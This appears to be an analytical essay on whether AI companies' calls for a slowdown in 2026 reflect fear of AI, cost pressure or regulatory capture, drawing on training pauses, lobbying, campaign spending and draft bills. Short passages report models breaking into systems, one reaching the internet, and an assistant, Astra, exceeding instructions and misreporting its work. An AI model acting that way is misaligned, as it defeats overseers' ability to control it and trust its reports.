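| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning, announced in August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability | Weeks of delayed research | Mostly repair |
| Anthropic suspends risky environments and tests, summer | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests | Some slower training | Repair |
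| OpenAI halts frontier training, September | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Part of about $580 million | Repair |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No release | Internal tests | Lost sales, amount unknown | Weak signal |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | No incident | Possibly $1.9 billion of revenue | Moderate signal |
| Anthropic delays using new models in research | 14 days per model | No incident | Some slower research | Weak signal |

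OpenAI's August pause went slightly beyond fixing a problem. The company followed its policy when it could have rewritten it, and it held back its largest run for more than two weeks while it gathered evidence that its models behaved well. But the July break-in alone would have justified most of what it did.

Sacks's remark about good business applies well to GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers do not want an assistant that goes beyond its instructions and misreports what it has done, so a company might withhold such a model for commercial reasons alone. Even so, OpenAI gave up an improved product it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, just before its annual developer conference.

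Anthropic's six-week delay would cost it about $1.9 billion in sales if the next model would raise monthly revenue by a fifth from October's level of about $6.75 billion. The delay would also use up much of a lead that Amodei measures in months.

This estimate may be too high. Anthropic may catch up later in training and release the model on time. It was short of computing power for customers, so chips not used for pretraining could earn money serving them. The delay was also partly meant to protect the weights from theft, which an executive would want even without fearing AI, because the weights are the company's most valuable property.

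Critics also doubt that the delay was voluntary. A post that Freedom Bunker reproduces accuses Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as restraint. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day when training begins. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's prospectus told investors about a deliberate delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. By November outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, and they may be able to check whether it keeps to the new date. The 14-day wait is harder to judge, because Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work.

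Two older decisions may have cost more. In the summer of 2022, Amodei chose not to release the first version of Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But Amodei couldn't have known this in advance, and holding back a model is stronger evidence of sincere fear when the person expects to lose more money by it. By early 2026, when Anthropic began withholding Mythos, he knew much better what a lead was worth. Withholding Mythos is therefore the stronger evidence, unless Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer it widely.

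### The releases continued

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, shortly before Amodei's essay, as TechRadar noted. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. OpenAI's frontier training was suspended at the time, but it had already finished GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's most powerful models so far, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November, with Mythos available only to organisations it had vetted. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that "we called for pacing, not pausing".

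Penn was right about what Amodei had proposed. A model released in September is also a poor test of a promise made that month, because the company did most of the work earlier. The time between releases is a better test, and it fell from about three months between Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 to about two between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Version numbers don't measure capability, and a smaller improvement may take less time, but customers saw no sign of a slowdown in the autumn.

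Anthropic was also inconsistent about outside testing. It did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In the same month, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks and laptops inside the company. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the inconsistency counts against its sincerity.

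### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. It hoped this would push competitors to do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar policies. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, which The Next Web described as weakening its safety pledge.

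The removal fits Anthropic's later argument that pausing alone only gives the lead to someone else. But a written commitment is most useful when it has become hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the race was getting faster. OpenAI still had a written threshold in August, and when Astra appeared to reach it, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is much looser because it depends entirely on what he and his colleagues believe at the time.

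Neither explanation fits the change well. Someone who feared AI should have been reluctant to give up a rule that could stop a dangerous model, and someone who wanted to spend less should have kept it as a respectable reason to train less. The removal fits best with a company that wanted to keep competing without being bound by an old promise.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the change made in February. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to develop faster, so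 they can't all have thought that Anthropic should slow down.

Amodei defended the company's strategy in his second essay, 12 days later. He admitted to "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the field by staying in front. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. He also points out that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set a good example from second place, so Anthropic does not need to lead just to have influence.

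### Buying more computing power

Anthropic kept buying computing power while its chief executive called for slower progress. On 18 September, Global Times listed Anthropic's recent deals with Lambda, Nscale and Amazon, which total more than $180 billion. Anthropic was also paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month.

These deals are strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants relief from spending, especially since the one with Amazon binds it until 2036.

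Anthropic's spending on computing raises doubts about whether Amodei sincerely fears his own company's progress. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of it went to training, research and internal use, and only about a quarter to serving customers. If the company divides its new capacity the same way, most of the money will go towards making AI advance faster.

But Anthropic may divide its computing capacity differently. It has been short of capacity for its customers, and safety work also needs chips, as OpenAI found when it expanded its monitoring. The contracts also last much longer than the one- or two-year slowdown Amodei has in mind, and a company that wanted to move slowly until 2028 would still need data centres after that. The best evidence would be a breakdown of how Anthropic uses the new capacity as it arrives. If the share going to capability research fell, the purchases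 would fit easily with a sincere fear of AI.

For a rough estimate of how much the deals should change a reader's mind, suppose again that each of the four combinations of motives starts with a 25% chance. A company that wants relief from spending might have a 20% chance of signing such contracts, whether or not its leaders are also afraid of AI. The chance might be 60% if fear is the only motive, because the company could need the capacity for customers and safety work, and 90% if neither motive is present. After the deals, the chance that relief from spending plays a part falls from 50% to 21%, and the chance that fear plays a part falls from 50% to 42%. The most likely combination, at 47%, is that neither motive explains the calls for a slowdown, which would leave other commercial motives, such as publicity or rules that keep competitors out.

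The result for fear depends heavily on the 0.6. If frightened executives would be just as likely as anyone else to buy chips for their customers, that figure should be 0.9, and the chance that fear plays a part stays at 50%. The chance that relief from spending plays a part still falls, to 18%.

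## What the companies lobbied for

A company can withdraw its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause, but it cannot repeal a law. Executives' lobbying is therefore a harder test of their warnings than the policies they write for themselves. They are likely to ask for limits on their own unreleased models if they fear AI, joint limits on training if they want to save money, and rules that burden newcomers if they want to keep out competitors. Much of the lobbying record also dates from before Amodei, Altman or Hassabis had called for a slowdown.

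### State laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing in a letter that such rules should come from Congress and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. Musk supported it, although he was building xAI at the time.

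Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked for changes to the bill, most importantly that the state not penalise developers before any harm had occurred. The legislature made many of these changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

State legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. California's next bill, SB 53, was the "watered-down successor" of SB 1047, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. It required large developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one (The Decoder's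 *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). OpenAI did not endorse it. In August it had asked Newsom to treat companies that had joined a federal or European safety agreement as complying with California's rules.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A trade association whose members include Google and Meta asked the governor to veto it. Jack Clark of Anthropic did not ask for a veto, but he complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill was a real risk to smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law, and Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support. A year after Clark's complaint, Amodei listed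 RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.

The bills changed more between 2024 and 2025 than the companies' positions did. Anthropic had objected to penalties before any harm had occurred in SB 1047 and to vague definitions in a bill that banned some releases. It gave its full support once legislators were mainly asking for disclosure. It already published a safety policy, so complying with SB 53 took little extra work. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and that rules written too early would have burdened companies and missed the real risks. That is a reasonable argument for transparency, but a company that only wanted light regulation could have made it too.

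Anthropic's support in 2026 for SB 315, an Illinois law, is better evidence of concern about safety, because the law requires independent audits, which can embarrass a company in a way that its own published policy cannot. The audits are required annually from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

### Federal pre-emption

When Congress pre-empts state laws, it overrides them with a federal law on the same subject. A company might want this because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty, or because the federal rules are weaker.

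OpenAI's position has changed twice. In 2023 it advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By March 2025 it was asking the White House to protect AI companies from hundreds of proposed state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google asked in the same consultation for federal law to override state laws. Later that year Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the White House was reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against its policies, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state safety rules across the country.

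In June 2026 OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation that included obligations for companies like itself. But according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), it described pre-emption in far more detail than the tests, danger thresholds and independent assessors on which the rest of the framework depended. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) that OpenAI wanted compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and an evaluation that each model must pass before release.

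OpenAI also endorsed mandatory outside audits, apparently those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced in July (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI was the most supportive company in the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a bipartisan bill, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

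Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. OpenAI, which supported the bill, had wanted this since 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face could explain why OpenAI pressed harder in September, but not why it published its framework in June, a month before the break-in. By June three states had acted without waiting for Congress, which gave companies that disliked state laws a new reason to want a federal one.

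OpenAI's lobbying record before 2026 is hard to explain by a need to spend less. The company was already losing a lot of money in 2025, the year it asked most plainly for freedom from regulation.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025, can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing directly to candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and its two founders together gave $50 million. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's political funds in 2025 (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, 2026).

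Public First, a network on the other side, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), both gifts were for public education and policy work and may not be used to influence elections. For some time, most newspapers assumed that the money could be used that way. Anthropic revealed the restriction on its first gift only when a reporter asked, and until then the gift had made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was (Transformer, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). Election filings show that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's election work (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

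| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter rules |
| Main AI-linked donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic (not for elections), Amodei |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races. The group's success rate is higher partly because it chose safe seats. It had the most influence in a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

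That victory led OpenAI's employees to protest, and Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told staff the matter had become "so much of a distraction". OpenAI says his first donation was personal. But Brockman also signed a White House safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf in September, while the group he had funded was still supporting candidates who opposed restrictions.

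Anthropic's gifts fit a sincere fear of AI, but they are weak evidence of it because they cost the company little. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $40 million in about five hours. Brockman's donation is more informative because it went against his company's public position. Someone who expected a catastrophe would have little reason to spend money to defeat a legislator who had tried to regulate the danger.

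Meta directed its money to the states, planning to put $20 million into a political group in California and $45 million into another for contests elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, used only an ordinary corporate fund that donates to both parties. Together, AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-linked groups before the elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

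### Tax credits and the "backstop"

Some of the most direct evidence about the spending argument comes from October 2025, when OpenAI asked the US government for financial help. It wrote to the White House's science office about a tax credit that pays back 35% of the cost of building a chip factory in the United States. OpenAI wanted Congress to extend the credit to AI data centres, the companies that make their servers, and electrical equipment such as transformers. It said this would lower the cost of capital and bring in private investment.

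A company gets this credit only if it builds something. Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion, so a credit on the full cost would be worth $28 billion to $35 billion for each gigawatt a developer completed and nothing for one it cancelled. The credit would make slowing down less attractive, since cancelling an $80 billion project would save only $52 billion. Most of the money would go to the owners of data centres, but OpenAI could hope for lower rents. OpenAI wanted to build more at lower cost, which conflicts with the capital-spending argument that it wanted to build less.

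On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for support from banks, private investors and perhaps government. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply because taxpayers would share the lenders' risk. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories.

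Friar's remark is good evidence that OpenAI was thinking about the limits of private finance ten months before Altman called for a slowdown. A critic could use it to make a strong version of the spending argument, in which OpenAI first tried to get public money and, when the government refused, turned to a slowdown as the next best way to survive.

Between November and July 2026, OpenAI raised more money from investors and added more than $250 billion to its planned spending on computing. If it had given up on growth, it would have cut its plans.

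Anthropic has also lobbied for faster construction. In 2025 it asked the White House to set a target of 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for AI by 2027. In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The sum is tiny, but neither effort would make sense for a company that wanted to build less. Both are compatible with a sincere fear of AI only if Anthropic's leaders think that safe AI also needs large amounts of computing power, or that America has to stay ahead of China.

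### Antitrust relief and the White House Accord

Amodei's request in September for relief from antitrust law is consistent with both fear of AI and a wish to save money. Companies can already describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But the department's answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the customers who sued in September, so Amodei had a practical reason to want more than the existing procedure offers.

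A better test of the companies' motives is who would set the limits. If Congress let the companies agree on limits, they could choose ones that saved money without reducing their profits. If a regulator set the limits, the companies would lose that choice. They would also have much less need for an antitrust waiver, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would come from legislation, and a regulator could extend it. His proposal counts against Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wanted a cartel.

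The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September, committed the companies to less. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to prevent their AI from breaking into other systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the White House gave the companies until the end of the year to hire the auditors.

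Reuters lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Signing doesn't show that a company fears AI, since Nvidia signed even though it would lose sales in a slowdown, and Meta signed two months after Zuckerberg dismissed his rivals' talk of doom. Nor does it show that a company wants to save money, because neither promise delays a training run. Any of the six would have found it awkward to refuse the president.

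### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

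The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In June Amodei had proposed a power to block models that also covered automated research that could speed up these dangers. The draft did not list automated research as a ground for halting a model, although AI that speeds up AI research was Amodei's main reason in September for wanting a slowdown.

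The word "imminent" would also limit the law's use. The botnet that Amodei feared in September would do far more than $1 billion of damage, but a judge might well decide that a danger six to twelve months away was not imminent.

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), collected objections from several people who had read the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier AI companies had offered. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no authority to write further rules as the technology changed, and a much narrower emergency power. He also noted that the government would not license the evaluators. If companies choose and pay their own, he argued, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome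 inspection.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, was angrier that the draft would stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making federal suspension very difficult. The department would have to explain in detail why nothing milder would prevent the disaster, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that the public might be less protected than under existing law.

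| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | SAFE AI Act, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Commerce secretary |
| Who inspects | Organisations licensed by the government | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on pace | None | None | A federal agency may set them |
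| Stronger state laws on the same subjects | Overridden, until a revision in November | Overridden | Left in force |

Anthropic had written in June that Congress should not override state law without a federal system at least as strong as the one Anthropic was proposing. Bores quoted this and pointed out that the draft was weaker than the June proposal, so it did not meet Anthropic's own condition.

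Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's proposals on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. Some members of Congress also had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. Cimino promised changes that would give the states a larger role. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answered that offering such a compromise as an opening position was a bad sign.

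Anthropic may have had another reason for the narrow emergency power. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company with that history could sincerely fear AI and still not trust this government with an easy way to shut it down, as Bullock acknowledged. That history explains why Anthropic would want a judge to decide, but not why the draft took powers away from the states or left out automated research.

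Anthropic's June draft contained no limit on training, so it does not support the idea that the company wanted relief from spending. It also would not have kept small competitors out. It covered only developers of very large models that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But critics have a good case if regulatory capture also means that established firms arrange weak rules for themselves. The draft would have given Anthropic a single set of federal rules, evaluators it could pay and strong protection against being stopped.

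### The bills before Congress in December

The politics had changed by the time Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. Many Democrats had won in the midterm elections, and on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, had published a revision that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Amodei's outline was far stronger than the October draft and also treated a federal law as a minimum in most areas, but it took this position on pre-emption 11 days after Trahan's revision did. His proposals for a waiting period and for control of models inside the companies are better evidence of what he wants, because they went further than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

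Two stronger proposals appeared in the same week as his essay. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. OpenAI would find this awkward to oppose, because it is essentially the licensing the company advocated in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain capability and how much it puts into developing them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

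The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, and in places goes beyond it. It would put the government's own evaluators inside Anthropic, whereas the company invited the outside inspectors who are there now. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, after Amodei's six to twelve months had passed. An executive who believed in that timetable should lobby to shorten the delay.

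The companies have had little time to respond to either proposal, but there is already one connection to Anthropic's money. Public First supported the election campaign of Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Amodei had given the network $1 million, so he helped fund a group whose candidate now wants to regulate the speed of his own company's research. He could not have known about the bill when he gave the money, but it is the kind of result he said he wanted.

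Amodei also supported three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology, including Nvidia's chips, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. OpenAI reportedly favours similar restrictions. These would slow Chinese developers, who make many of the cheap open-weight models that threaten both companies' prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who studies monopoly power, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable. Export controls serve both safety concerns and commercial interests, and they cost an American AI company almost nothing, so supporting them is weak evidence of which motive matters more.

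### Which explanation each act fits

| Act | Best fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047, 2024 | None of the three | They wanted fewer rules |
| Anthropic gives qualified support to SB 1047, 2024 | None clearly | It first asked for weaker enforcement |
| Anthropic supports SB 53, 2025 | Fear, weakly | The law cost it little |
| Anthropic supports Illinois's audit law, 2026 | Fear | Outsiders would check its work |
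| OpenAI asks for pre-emption, 2025 | None of the three | It offered only voluntary cooperation |
| OpenAI asks for tax credits, 2025 | None of the three | The credit rewards faster building |
| OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules, 2026 | Fear or capture | It accepted duties and would have escaped state laws |
| Brockman funds Leading the Future | None of the three | The group opposes delays to AI development |
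| Anthropic gives $40 million to Public First Action | Fear, weakly | The sum was small for Anthropic |
| Amodei asks for antitrust relief, September 2026 | Fear or relief from spending | Either requires coordination |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord | None clearly | Companies with opposite interests signed |
| Anthropic circulates its draft bill | Capture | It protected large developers from being stopped |
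| Amodei and OpenAI support chip export controls | Fear or capture | Only foreign competitors would slow down |
| Amodei proposes a waiting period and control of internal models | Fear | The leading company would lose most |

Only the request for antitrust relief fits a wish to spend less, and it fits fear equally well. Several of the acts in the table suggest that companies dislike being regulated, a simpler motive that the debate about a slowdown tends to overlook.

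Anthropic has supported more safety laws than OpenAI, Google or Meta, but since 2024 it has been more comfortable with disclosure and inspection than with giving officials the power to stop it. OpenAI has called first for licensing, then for deregulation, and then for mandatory federal rules, while its president paid for a campaign against restrictions. Google has been quieter, but it opposed SB 1047 and asked for pre-emption, which fits poorly with Hassabis's proposal for a body that would test models before release. Meta has been the most consistent, since both its lobbying and Zuckerberg's public statements favour fewer limits.

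Anthropic lobbied hardest for restraint, although it had an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and enough cash to cover the next year's computing costs. If heavy spending drove the calls for restraint, OpenAI should have lobbied hardest, because its finances are the weakest. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta and Google, which can fall back on older businesses, showed little interest in binding limits. That fits the spending argument, but they had shown just as little interest in 2024, when they were spending much less on AI.

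The change in OpenAI's position fits the argument about spending somewhat better. Its losses grew in 2026, the same year it began asking for mandatory rules. But the rules it supported would have required tests and audits, which add to a developer's costs, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act would have made OpenAI or its competitors train fewer models.
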